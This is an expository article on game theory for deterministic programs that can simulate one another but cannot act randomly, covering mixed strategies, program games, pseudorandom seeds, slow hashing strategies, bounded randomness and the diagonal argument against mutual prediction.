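# Game theory for deterministic players that can simulate one another but cannot act pseudorandomly

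## Games, mixed strategies and players that are programs

Game theory studies decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Its standard models let every participant, or player, act at random, for example by tossing a coin, so that opponents cannot know its next move. A computer program with no source of randomness cannot do this, because anyone with its code and enough computing time can run it in advance and see what it will do. The theory of such players concerns what happens to equilibrium and cooperation when players can predict one another by simulation but cannot compute moves that look random to an opponent. It also draws on computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, and on cryptography, where researchers worked out how a deterministic rule can produce output that looks random.

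### Games and equilibria

A game in strategic form consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing the others' actions. *Game Theory Basics I* (Nachbar 2023), a set of lecture notes for economists, uses these numbers to represent how players choose. A player picks whatever gives it the higher payoff or, where chance is involved, the higher expected payoff.

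A *pure strategy* is a single action. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and the player chooses at random according to those probabilities. A pure strategy is the special case in which one action has probability 1. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. But some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. The simplest is matching pennies, which Budinich and Fortnow (2011) study in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*.

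In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. The matcher wins if the faces agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In the table below, the rows are the matcher's actions, and the matcher's payoff is listed first.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Hu's *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (2008) scores the game this way, while most textbooks use +1 and −1. Adding 1 to the textbook payoffs and halving them gives the table above. As Nachbar explains, adding a constant to a player's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number does not change its best responses. The payoffs here add up to 1 in every cell, but the game still counts as zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

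No cell of the table is an equilibrium, since in each of them the loser would have done better to turn its coin over. How much a player can count on depends on what it is able to do:

- With one fixed action, the matcher can guarantee nothing. Heads earns 0 if the mismatcher plays tails, and tails earns 0 if the mismatcher plays heads. The best of these worst cases, the *pure maximin value*, is 0.
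- With a coin to toss, the matcher can play heads with probability $p$. It then expects $p$ against heads and $1-p$ against tails. The smaller of the two is largest at $p = 1/2$, where both equal 1/2. The mismatcher can secure 1/2 by the same method, and since there is only 1 to share, neither can secure more. The *mixed value* is therefore 1/2.
- If the matcher sees the mismatcher's coin before it moves, it copies the face and gets 1.

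In the only equilibrium, both players toss fair coins. A player can announce its probabilities and still have an expected payoff of 1/2, as long as it hides the result of the toss. Each round needs a fresh toss, so equilibrium play over $n$ rounds uses $n$ random bits, as Budinich and Fortnow point out.

### A game in which randomness guarantees nothing

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry last revised in 2025, names the payoffs *R* (reward, for mutual cooperation), *P* (punishment, for mutual defection), *T* (temptation, for a lone defector) and *S* (sucker, for a lone cooperator), and requires that $T > R > P > S$. Nachbar's version has $T = 6$, $R = 4$, $P = 1$ and $S = 0$:

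| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whether the other player cooperates (6 instead of 4) or defects (1 instead of 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Always cooperating guarantees a player only 0, while always defecting guarantees 1, so the pure maximin value is 1, the mutual-defection payoff. Randomizing does not raise this value. Against a defector, a player who cooperates with probability $p$ expects $pS + (1-p)P$, which is $1 - p$ with these numbers and is highest when $p = 0$. The same holds for any payoffs in the required order, because a weighted average of *S* and *P* cannot exceed *P*.

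If the temptation were 10 instead of 6, mixing could also benefit both players. Two players who each cooperated with probability 4/5 would expect 4.2 apiece, a little more than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The Encyclopedia's entry distinguishes such cases by the condition that *R* is less than the average of *T* and *S*. But neither player can guarantee itself 4.2. If the opponent defects, the mixing player expects 0.2.

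In the Prisoner's Dilemma, seeing the other player's move first doesn't raise the payoff a player can guarantee either. The player will still defect, and can still be sure only of 1. The table below compares the Prisoner's Dilemma with matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, which Nachbar scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

| What a player can guarantee itself | One fixed action | A mixed strategy | A move made after seeing the other's |
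|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So without randomness, a player's security level is half a point lower in matching pennies, a whole point lower in rock-paper-scissors, and unchanged in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Prediction could affect the Prisoner's Dilemma only by making one player's move depend on the other's.

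### Players that are programs

A *deterministic player* is one whose program and input fix its move, with no random source. For example, a program for matching pennies might find the thousandth prime number, divide it by 4, and play heads if the remainder is 1 and tails if it is 3. The thousandth prime is 7919, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the program plays tails. The program's author may not have known this in advance, but the move was already fixed, and anyone who does the arithmetic can predict it.

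*Decision Theories*, an online essay, describes a tournament between such players. Programmers submit programs to represent them, and the programs play one-on-one in a series of games. If the programs can also read each other's code, game theorists call the contest a program game. A programmer could toss a coin to decide which program to submit, but the choice is already fixed when an opponent runs the code, so the submitted program plays a pure strategy.

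Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a formal model of this situation. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) they take an ordinary two-player game and give one player, the simulator, an extra action: pay a cost $c$, learn which move the other player (the simulated player) will make, and play a best response to it. They measure what this knowledge is worth by a simple difference. From the payoff that the simulator would expect if it could answer each move separately, they subtract the payoff of its best single reply to the whole mix:

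$$\text{VoI}(\pi_2) = \sum_b \pi_2(b)\,\max_a u_1(a,b) \;-\; \max_{a} u_1(a,\pi_2).$$

Here $\pi_2(b)$ is the probability that the simulated player makes move $b$, and $u_1$ is the simulator's payoff. In matching pennies, against an opponent who mixes evenly, the first term is 1 and the second is 1/2. Knowing the opponent's move therefore raises the matcher's expected payoff by 1/2, so the matcher will simulate if doing so reduces its payoff by less than that. Mixing evenly, which prevents exploitation in the ordinary game, then no longer protects the opponent.

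It fails because simulation in this model reveals the move that the mix produced. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) treats that as one of two cases, which differ in whether the simulator can predict the other player's source of randomness. In *pure-strategy simulation* it can, so it learns the exact action, while in *mixed-strategy simulation* it learns only the probabilities. Against a fair coin in matching pennies, the matcher gets 1 with pure-strategy simulation. With mixed-strategy simulation it learns only that heads and tails are equally likely, and its expected payoff is 1/2. The two cases are the same when the simulated player is deterministic, because all its probabilities are 0 or 1 and therefore reveal its move.

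### Simulation and statistics

*Faithful simulation* means computing exactly the move that another player will make, by running its program or an equivalent one. The simulator needs the code, the input that the program will receive, and enough time to finish the run before its own move is due. The program must also behave the same way in the simulation as in the game. In their leading example, where a customer simulates an AI system before trusting it with her savings, Kovařík and colleagues therefore have to assume that the system either does not learn that it is in a simulation or cannot react to the fact. Faithful simulation is impossible if the program chooses between two moves by flipping a truly random, fair coin, because a second copy flipping its own coin would make the same move only half the time.

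People usually predict each other from past behavior rather than by simulating each other. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook of decision theory, concludes that players need one of these two routes to end up in an equilibrium. Either each can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its end point, or they have met often enough to know each other's habits. It is not enough that all of them are rational, know the payoffs, and know this of each other. The textbook's counterexample is a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, in which the row player has two actions that do equally well against the column player's equilibrium move. Only one of these actions belongs to the equilibrium. If the column player foresaw the other, they would switch to a move that makes the row player lose 2, but the assumptions don't give the column player that foresight.

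Replicating a program's computation can give a different prediction from experience of its past play. Suppose a program plays heads for fifty rounds and its code tells it to play tails in the fifty-first. An observer who relies on the record will bet on heads in that round and lose, but running the code would reveal the switch to tails. Experience can be more useful when the code is secret and the pattern is simple. For example, an opponent who has watched a player choose rock ten times in a row can try paper without seeing the player's code.

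Hu separates the two kinds of prediction by changing the order of play. His players have no random devices and can use only strategies they can compute. In the vertical game, the rounds are played in sequence, and a strategy maps the opponent's past moves to the next move. In the horizontal game, all the rounds are played at once. Hu borrows an older example in which two air commanders must choose tactics for all their pilots before a large number of identical dogfights. Neither commander has past moves from which to predict the other's choices statistically, but one who can simulate the other and compute the full list of orders will still win every fight that the right response can win.

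A deterministic player can still be unpredictable to an opponent that is unable to compute its moves. Nachbar notes that the probabilities in a mixed strategy can describe either a physical device or the opponent's uncertainty about a player who follows a fixed rule. A captain of the submarine USS *Lapon* used a physical device when, as the story goes, he threw dice so that nobody could anticipate his manoeuvres. The program that plays by the remainder of the thousandth prime follows a fixed rule, but to somebody who has no means of finding that prime, it may as well be tossing a coin. A rule is *pseudorandom* to an opponent that, with the resources it has, cannot guess the output better than chance.

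### Who needs to be unpredictable

Whatever a player believes about its opponent, some single action does as well as any mix, so the player never needs randomness to respond well. This is because the expected payoff of a mix is an average of the payoffs of its actions, and an average cannot be higher than its highest member. Nachbar proves that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action to which it gives positive probability is a best response by itself. A player that knows its opponent's move can simply choose the best reply to it. In matching pennies, the matcher can be a very short program that runs the mismatcher's program and copies the result, which earns 1 provided that the run finishes.

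The copying program is itself deterministic, so a mismatcher who could work out its move would play the opposite face and win the 1. A predictor can therefore do without randomness only until another player can predict it, when its guarantee falls back to the pure maximin value of 0. By flipping coins, each player could have guaranteed an expected payoff of 1/2. The central question is what replaces that guarantee when every player is a program that others may be able to run, and none of them can compute a move that its opponents cannot.

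## What makes a computed strategy unpredictable to an opponent

Whether a deterministic player's moves are pseudorandom depends on the opponent, so a precise definition has to include what that opponent knows and how much it can compute.

### Guessing better than chance

Suppose that a player's moves in repeated matching pennies are $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$. A *predictor* is a program that takes everything the opponent knows before round $i$, including the earlier moves and any code it has read, and outputs a guess at $x_i$. The opponent can use only those predictors that finish before its own move is due. The moves are unpredictable to it, up to an advantage of $\varepsilon$, if every such predictor $P$ satisfies

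$$\Pr[\,P(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = x_i\,] \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \varepsilon \quad\text{in every round } i.$$

The matcher gets 1 when the coins agree and 0 when they differ, so its expected payoff equals its chance of guessing the opponent's move. If it guesses right with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, its expected payoff is $\varepsilon$ above the game's mixed-strategy value of 1/2. Conversely, because each of the matcher's moves is a guess, a program with an expected payoff of $1/2 + \varepsilon$ predicts the opponent's move with an advantage of $\varepsilon$ over chance. An advantage of 0.01 gives, on average, ten extra wins in 1,000 rounds.

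In rock-paper-scissors, a blind guess is right one time in three. A player who guesses right with probability $1/3 + \varepsilon$ and plays the move that beats its guess expects to gain $3\varepsilon/2$ per round if its wrong guesses lead to ties and losses equally often.

A deterministic player's next move is already settled, so the definition must specify where its probability comes from. A single move of a single program cannot satisfy the definition with a small $\varepsilon$, because one of two fast predictors, one that always guesses heads and one that always guesses tails, is certain to be right. The opponent just doesn't know which one to use. Cryptographers let the player draw a random seed before play and take the probability over all possible seeds. Theorists of algorithmic randomness instead count how often a predictor is right over an infinite sequence of moves. They can't use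 a finite sequence, because some predictor has the whole sequence stored in its code.

### Coins, secret seeds, slow code and complicated functions

A coin toss is unpredictable to everyone, including an opponent with unlimited computing time, because there is nothing to compute.

A *private seed* lets a player replace many coin tosses with a few. The player draws a random string of, say, 256 bits, keeps it secret, and feeds it to a generator, a deterministic program that expands it into a much longer list of moves. The opponent cannot simulate the player faithfully without the seed, even if it knows the generator's code. At most it can work out how likely each move is over all the seeds, which Kovařík and colleagues call mixed-strategy simulation.

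This protection works only if the opponent's computing time is limited. An opponent with unlimited time could run the generator on all $2^{256}$ seeds, discard those that don't fit the moves so far, and guess the move that most of the remaining seeds produce. Each wrong guess would eliminate at least half of the remaining seeds, so the opponent would guess wrong at most 256 times, however long the game lasted.

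A secret seed also does not protect a player if the generator's output is predictable without it. One common type of generator repeatedly multiplies the current number by $a$, adds $c$, and keeps the remainder after division by a power of 2. Designers choose odd values for $a$ and $c$ to make the sequence run as long as possible before it repeats. The numbers then alternate between even and odd, so a player that plays heads on even numbers and tails on odd ones will alternate between heads and tails forever, whatever its seed.

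This type of failure has decided real games. Billings (1999) ran a rock-paper-scissors contest for computer programs that included a reference player called "Random (Optimal)", which relied on the library function random(). If its moves had been truly random, no program could have expected to do better than break even against it. Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus that reverse-engineered random() and scored 100% against it. Billings had said beforehand that cracking random() was not in the spirit of the competition, so Nostradamus won only an unofficial class.

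Slow code can make a player unpredictable even if it has no secrets. The opponent can read the player's program and all its inputs, but has to move before it can finish running the program. This protection lasts only until the opponent gets more time or a faster machine.

A complicated function may give no protection, because an opponent that cannot compute it may still guess its values well. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player uses decimal digits of π, starting too far out for its opponent to compute. The player divides each digit by 3 and plays rock if the remainder is 0, paper if it is 1, and scissors if it is 2. Four of the ten digits (0, 3, 6 and 9) give rock, while three give paper and three give scissors. If all digits are equally common, as they appear to be, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, without computing any digits. The player could remove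 this bias by skipping every 9.

### Hard on some inputs or hard on most

A function is hard in the *worst case* if every fast program gets it wrong on some inputs. It is hard *on average* if every fast program gets it wrong on a substantial share of randomly chosen inputs. A player that wants to be unpredictable needs a strong form of average-case hardness, in which every fast program is wrong on nearly half the inputs.

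A strategy that is infeasible to compute exactly can still be predictable almost all the time. For example, the two players in matching pennies could both see a fresh random 600-digit number each round. One of them finds the number's smallest prime factor and plays tails if this factor leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and heads otherwise. No publicly known method finds the smallest factor of every such number in a practical amount of time, so this player would need some special means of doing it, and the opponent can't compute the rule exactly. But the answer is heads for the half of all numbers that are even, and tails for the third of the rest that are divisible by 3. Dividing by every prime below a million gives the answer for about 96% of the numbers. If the opponent tosses a coin for the others, it guesses right about 98% of the time, and as the matcher it would earn about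 0.98 per round.

This is why cryptographers do not build generators on worst-case hardness alone. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. A proof would establish worst-case hardness, but it is not known whether it would also imply the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs.

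### Rock-paper-scissors with 100 million steps

Slow public code is the least familiar of these protections. A thought experiment from an online discussion of decision theory shows how it could work. Authors submit programs to a rock-paper-scissors tournament, all written in the same language, which has no random function. Each program receives its opponent's source code and has 100 million steps to choose a move. A program that stops without choosing loses 2 points, which is worse than losing the round.

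The proposed strategy uses SHA-512, a standard *hash function*, which turns any input into 512 bits with no visible relation to it. The programmer picks a random starting value $x$ and writes it into the program. The program repeatedly replaces $x$ with SHA-512($x$) until its time has nearly run out. It then divides the last value by 3 and uses the remainder to choose rock, paper or scissors.

Suppose one hash takes 1,000 steps. The program can then compute 99,999 hashes and use the last 1,000 steps to produce its move. A rival that has read the code knows how the program chooses its move, but it must compute the same 99,999 hashes to learn what the move is. This leaves it 1,000 steps to read the program, recognise what it does, copy out the starting value and choose a reply. If these tasks take longer, the rival runs out of time and loses 2 points. It can stop early and guess, but its chance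 of being right is then at most one in three.

So no program that runs within 100 million steps can have an expected payoff above 0 against the hashing program. Another hashing program with its own random starting value also has an expected payoff of 0, so it is a best response. Two such programs are therefore in equilibrium, with the same expected payoffs as if each had rolled a fair three-sided die. Taking the remainder introduces practically no bias, because there are about $10^{154}$ possible hash values and remainder 0 belongs to just one more of them than each of the other two remainders.

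The argument depends on how the author chooses the starting value. If it is a well-known value, a rival author could run the whole chain of hashes in advance and submit a one-line program that plays the winning reply. An author who can download all the other programs before submitting could do the same to each of them. Programs in the tournament cannot act randomly, but their authors can, and the hashing strategy works only if they choose the starting value at random. That value is a private seed until the authors submit their programs, after which it is public and only the slowness of the computation protects the player.

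The hashing program must also use the fastest possible implementation of SHA-512. A rival whose implementation is 1% faster finishes the chain with about a million steps to spare, which is plenty of time to reply. A mathematical shortcut that reached the end of the chain without computing every hash would also give the rival time to reply.

People who attack hash functions have a strong reason to look for such shortcuts, because a faster way to hash repeatedly would let them find *collisions*, which are pairs of inputs with the same hash, sooner. The cr.yp.to blog (2017) describes a standard way to search for collisions, the parallel rho method. Each processor starts from a random input and hashes repeatedly until it reaches a value that begins with a set number of zeros.

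We can roughly estimate how fast a shortcut to the end of a chain of hashes must be to help find collisions in SHA-512. Let $N = 2^{512}$ be the number of possible hash values, and suppose that SHA-512 behaves like a randomly chosen function. If two chains of $n$ hashes reach the same value at the same step, they stay together and end on the same value. The chance of this is about $n/N$ for any two chains. Since $k$ chains form about $k^2/2$ pairs, a searcher needs about $\sqrt{2N/n}$ chains to expect one merger, and can then retrace the two chains to find the collision. A search without a shortcut takes on the order of $\sqrt{2N}$ hashes. If the shortcut takes as much work as $C$ hashes, the new search takes the work of about $C\sqrt{2N/n}$ hashes, which is an improvement only if $C < \sqrt{n}$.

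For a chain of 100,000 hashes, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 316, so the difficulty of finding collisions in SHA-512 is evidence against a shortcut that computes the chain with the work of about 300 hashes. But in the tournament, a shortcut that took the work of 99,000 hashes would be enough, and the difficulty of finding collisions is much weaker evidence against that.

More processors would not help the rival finish sooner, because the tournament program computes a single chain in which each hash needs the result of the one before it. A collision search does run faster on more hardware, because its chains are independent. For $n$-bit hashes, the cr.yp.to blog gives a search time of about $2^{n/4}$ with $2^{n/4}$ units of hardware, or $2^{n/3}$ with $2^{n/6}$ units.

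A rival whose processor can take 200 million steps in the same time finishes the chain halfway through, plays the winning reply, and gets 1 in every game. The hashing player's payoff drops from 0 to −1, its pure maximin value. A smaller speed advantage is enough if it leaves the rival time to read the code and reply. A private seed is much less vulnerable to faster opponents. If an opponent who tries every seed doubles its speed, a 256-bit seed becomes only as weak as a 255-bit seed was before.

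The faster player can also hash for longer than its slower opponent can follow. It can therefore predict the opponent and remain unpredictable itself.

### Random to an observer with limited time

The hashing program has to be unpredictable only once. For a long sequence of deterministic moves, a definition of randomness must account for the observer's limits. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives such a definition and illustrates it with bets on distant digits of π.

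In Oesterheld and colleagues' simplest example, an agent chooses between a sure payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory assumes that agents know all mathematical facts, so it only recommends computing the digit and taking that option if it is 1. No real agent can compute that digit. They think an agent that can't guess the digit better than chance should take the 0.6, as it would if the other option were a coin toss.

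The definition of "better than chance" here uses a sequence of bets in which round $t$ concerns the $2^t$-th binary digit. The positions have to grow this fast because, if round $t$ used the $t$-th digit, an agent could compute the digits as it went along. Round 40 concerns digit 1,099,511,627,776, and an agent whose computing time grows slowly from round to round soon can't compute the required digit in time.

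Their definition is a version of *von Mises-Wald-Church randomness* with a time limit. Let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be the outcomes and $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ the averages that they are supposed to have, which for coin-like moves are all 1/2. An observer may bet on some rounds and skip others. Let $S$ be the set of rounds it bets on, and $S_{<T}$ those that come before round $T$. The sequence is random for a time limit $h(t)$ if

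$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\;\frac{1}{|S_{<T}|}\sum_{t\in S_{<T}} (y_t-\mu_t)\;=\;0$$

for every infinite set $S$ whose members the observer can pick out in time $O(h(t))$, meaning at most a constant multiple of $h(t)$ for large $t$, from the information it has in round $t$. In other words, no rule that is fast enough can select in advance a set of rounds whose outcomes have a different average.

A player in matching pennies can protect itself by playing heads for each 1 in such a sequence and tails for each 0. Suppose the matcher computes its guesses within the time limit. It can then identify, within that limit, the rounds in which it guesses heads. If there are infinitely many of these rounds, the player plays heads in half of them in the long run. The same is true of the rounds in which the matcher guesses tails. The matcher is therefore right half the time, and its average payoff tends to 1/2.

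The definition includes "the information it has" because a slow observer with a good hint can predict a digit that a fast observer without the hint cannot. Oesterheld and colleagues allow an option to come with such a hint, for example a remark that the trillionth digit of π is 2. Published calculations of π run past 100 trillion digits, so an observer with access to those files can look up the answers for the first 46 rounds.

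It is an assumption that the digits of π satisfy the definition. Oesterheld and colleagues say they know of no result on whether anyone can guess the $n$-th digit better than chance in less than about $n$ steps. They also point out that mathematicians consider this notion of randomness quite weak. One reason is that it concerns only the long run, so a player could open with a million heads in a row and still satisfy it. Another is Jean Ville's 1939 result that, for any countable collection of selection rules, there is a sequence that passes all their tests although the share of heads never falls below one half. An opponent who bet on heads every round against such a player would never be behind, though its average advantage would shrink to zero. A seeded generator that satisfies the round-by-round definition with a tiny $\varepsilon$ has neither weakness.

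### When a player can simulate but cannot be pseudorandom

A player with enough time can make itself unpredictable to slower opponents without a seed or any unproven assumption. Suppose it will face one of 1,000 known prediction programs but isn't told which. It opens an imaginary account for each program, with a balance of 1/1000. In each round it runs all the programs and bets a fixed fraction $\delta$ of each account's balance on that program's guess, so the account gains or loses the amount staked. Playing heads and playing tails would change the total balance by equal and opposite amounts, so the player can always choose a move that doesn't increase the total, and it does so every round.

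The total then never exceeds 1, and neither does any single account. But if a program guessed right in a share $1/2+\varepsilon$ of $n$ rounds, and the player had set $\delta = 2\varepsilon$, the program's account would hold

$$\frac{1}{1000}\,(1+2\varepsilon)^{(1/2+\varepsilon)n}\,(1-2\varepsilon)^{(1/2-\varepsilon)n}\;\ge\;\frac{e^{2\varepsilon^2 n}}{1000}.$$

Since this is at most 1, $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{\ln(1000)/(2n)}$. Over 10,000 rounds this bound is about 0.019, so if a player sets $\delta$ accordingly, none of the programs succeeds more than about 52% of the time.

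This player is unpredictable because it can simulate. But it needs more time than all 1,000 programs together, and an opponent with enough time to run the same procedure would foresee every move. If the player loses this time advantage and has no other source of unpredictability, it can still simulate but is no longer unpredictable. In the table below, "yes" under simulation assumes that the player has the opponent's code and inputs and that the run finishes in time.

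| Situation | Can the player simulate? | Can it be pseudorandom to the opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent can run everything the player can run, on the same inputs and with time to reply | Yes | No |
| The player has no private seed, and the opponent has no more time than the player | Yes | Possibly, with slow code |
| The player has a private seed, and one-way functions exist | Yes | Yes |
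| The player has a private seed, and no one-way functions exist | Yes | Only for about as many moves as the seed has bits |

If the opponent can run every program the player can run, no rule, however intricate, makes the player unpredictable, because the opponent can run the same rule and get the same move. The player may still be able to simulate the opponent, because the program the opponent actually uses can be much simpler than the most demanding one it could run. For example, if the opponent plays heads on odd rounds and tails on even ones, the player can discover this pattern and exploit it. But the opponent could still have predicted the player's replies by simulating the player.

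A player also needs no private seed to simulate an opponent, because running the opponent's program requires only that program's inputs. But without a seed, the player's only protection against being predicted is slow code, which uses up the time that simulation needs. The hashing program spends nearly all of its 100 million steps on its own move, so it has too few left to work out its opponent's. If only the opponent has a private seed, the player cannot simulate it faithfully.

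A generator's moves are easy to compute from its seed, but an opponent who wants to predict them has to work backwards from the moves to a seed. If no one-way functions exist, efficient programs can do this for most seeds. The opponent finds a seed that fits the play so far and runs the generator forward. This is not a full proof, since many seeds may fit a short record, but cryptographers have shown that secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Without them, the player could still use the bits of its seed directly as moves, which would be as good as coin tosses until they ran out. Simulation would become more powerful, because running a program forward does not depend on anything being hard to invert, and the player could now also recover its opponents' seeds.

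Slow public code might keep some value even if one-way functions don't exist. A one-way function requires a very large gap in difficulty, because it must be easy to compute and infeasible to invert. A player that chooses its move by hashing needs a much smaller gap: the move takes 100 million steps to compute, and nobody can compute it in 99 million.

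## Why two deterministic players cannot both predict each other

A program that spends all its time hashing is unpredictable only to rivals that lack the time to simulate it. But in matching pennies, two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly and both act on the prediction, even if each has the other's code and unlimited time.

### The diagonal argument

Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let $a$ be the matcher's move and $b$ the mismatcher's. Suppose that:

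1. The matcher correctly computes $b$ before it moves.
2. The matcher plays the face it computed, so $a = b$.
3. The mismatcher correctly computes $a$ before it moves.
4. The mismatcher plays the opposite face, so $b = 1 - a$.

Substituting $b = 1 - a$ into $a = b$ gives $a = 1 - a$, so $a$ would have to be 1/2, which is not a move. Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. The standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop works the same way. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.

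The contradiction arises whether the players predict by running each other's code, proving theorems about it or finding a shortcut. Determinism makes the contradiction surprising, because somebody with a deterministic player's code and enough time could compute its move, but determinism doesn't cause the contradiction.

At least one of the four assumptions is false. If the matcher fails to compute $b$, the mismatcher can win, and if the mismatcher fails to compute $a$, the matcher can win. Both players can predict correctly only if at least one of them doesn't act on their prediction. For example, a matcher that always plays heads may correctly predict that the mismatcher will play tails, and still lose.

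In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual prediction causes no contradiction, because each player can predict that the other will defect, and can then defect as well. If two players each predict the other's move correctly and play a best response to it, their moves form a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium by definition. So the contradiction arises exactly in games that have no such equilibrium.

The contradiction disappears if $a$ and $b$ can be probabilities, because $a = 1 - a$ then has the solution 1/2. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, an online essay, describes this as the usual remedy. Each player can read the other's plan but not its random bits, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that some pair of plans is consistent. The theorem does not guarantee that the players will find such a pair by revising their plans in response to each other.

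### An endless chain of simulations

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish. The matcher runs the mismatcher's program, which begins by running the matcher's program, and so on, so no copy ever returns a move.

Simulation can also run forever in a game where both players want to match. Heads-heads and tails-tails are both consistent outcomes, but two programs that wait for each other's answer never reach either one. Plain simulation can therefore fail even when mutual prediction is logically possible. Programmers can stop the chain of simulations, for example by giving each copy a small chance of moving without simulating.

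Philosophers came across this problem in a debate about human choice. In the 1960s Michael Scriven argued that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined an "avoider" who wants above all not to be predicted. The avoider repeats the predictor's calculation, learns the prediction, and does something else.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in this argument, that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations against each other. They saw no reason to believe this, because how much each player must calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose that repeating someone's calculation takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. If the predictor can do $P$ steps and the avoider $V$, the predictor finishes only if $P \ge V + 1$ and the avoider only if $V \ge P + 1$, so they can't both finish.

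The premise that both players can finish simulating each other is easy to miss because two similar statements are true. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough time to finish simulating it, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough time to do the same. It doesn't follow that both players in a single pair could finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction comes true. If neither finishes, both have to guess.

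If the avoider has enough time, the predictor gains nothing by foreseeing the trick and reversing its answer, which is a common first reply to Scriven. Lewis and Richardson point out that the predictor must settle on some final answer however often it reverses itself, and the avoider can repeat the reversals. But unlimited time doesn't rescue Scriven's argument, because if the avoider can have it, so can the predictor, and each may then go on calculating forever.

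### One more step

A limit on the depth of simulation breaks the chain. Suppose that a program of depth 0 plays heads without simulating anything, while a program of depth $k$ assumes that its opponent has depth $k-1$, runs that program and plays the winning reply. The moves then repeat every four levels:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads |
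| Mismatcher | Heads | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads | Tails |

The player who is exactly one level deeper wins. For example, a matcher of depth 3 and a mismatcher of depth 2 both play tails, so the matcher wins. A mismatcher of depth 3 plays heads while a matcher of depth 2 plays tails, so the mismatcher wins. When the depths are equal, the matcher wins if the depth is even and the mismatcher wins if it is odd, so the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the programs.

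Greater depth alone is not an advantage. A matcher that is three levels deeper than its opponent loses every time, because it replies to an opponent two levels deeper than the real one. To benefit from its extra time, the matcher must run the program its opponent actually uses, including that program's depth limit.

*Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* describes a more general hierarchy, in which a strategy at one level takes the opponent's lower-level strategy as its input. If one of two players is a level above the other, the recursion ends in a definite pair of actions. But two identical programs that each try to find the other's level and go one higher will loop. With three players, putting one a level above the others doesn't rule out loops, because once the highest player has settled on a strategy, the other two are still at the same level and can loop.

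### No predictor is the best in its own class

Time limits also restrict the prediction of sequences that do not react to the predictor at all. Suppose that a predictor gives a probability to each possible next bit of a sequence, and let $P_L(n)$ be the probability that predictor $L$ gives to the first $n$ bits that actually occur. $L$ *dominates* another predictor $s$ if there is a constant $K$ such that

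$$P_s(n) \le K\,P_L(n) \quad\text{for every } n.$$

So $s$ can do better than $L$ only by a bounded factor, however long the sequence. In general, no predictor that runs in $O(f(n))$ time can dominate all the others that run in $O(f(n))$ time. A predictor that did would be an ideal opponent-modeller for that time limit.

The proof uses $f(n) = 2^n$ and a sequence of bits, some of which are harder to compute than others. Let $g(n)$ be the number of times that 2 divides $n$. For example, $g(12) = 2$. Computing the $n$-th bit takes about $2^n g(n)$ steps, and we assume that nobody with less time can guess it better than chance.

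Any predictor $L$ in the class takes at most $c \cdot 2^n$ steps, for some whole number $c$, so it has to guess the bits for which $g(n)$ is greater than $c$. A rival that takes $(c+1) \cdot 2^n$ steps is also in the class, because the notation $O(\cdot)$ ignores constant factors. The rival can compute every bit that $L$ can, plus those for which $g(n) = c+1$. It gives each of these extra bits a probability of 1, while $L$ can do no better than 1/2. Since there are infinitely many extra bits, the ratio of the probability that the rival gives to the sequence so far to the probability that $L$ gives it grows without limit.

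If $c = 3$, for example, the extra bits are numbers 16, 48, 80 and so on, one in every 32. After 3,200 bits there have been 100 extra bits, and the rival has given the sequence a probability $2^{100}$ times higher.

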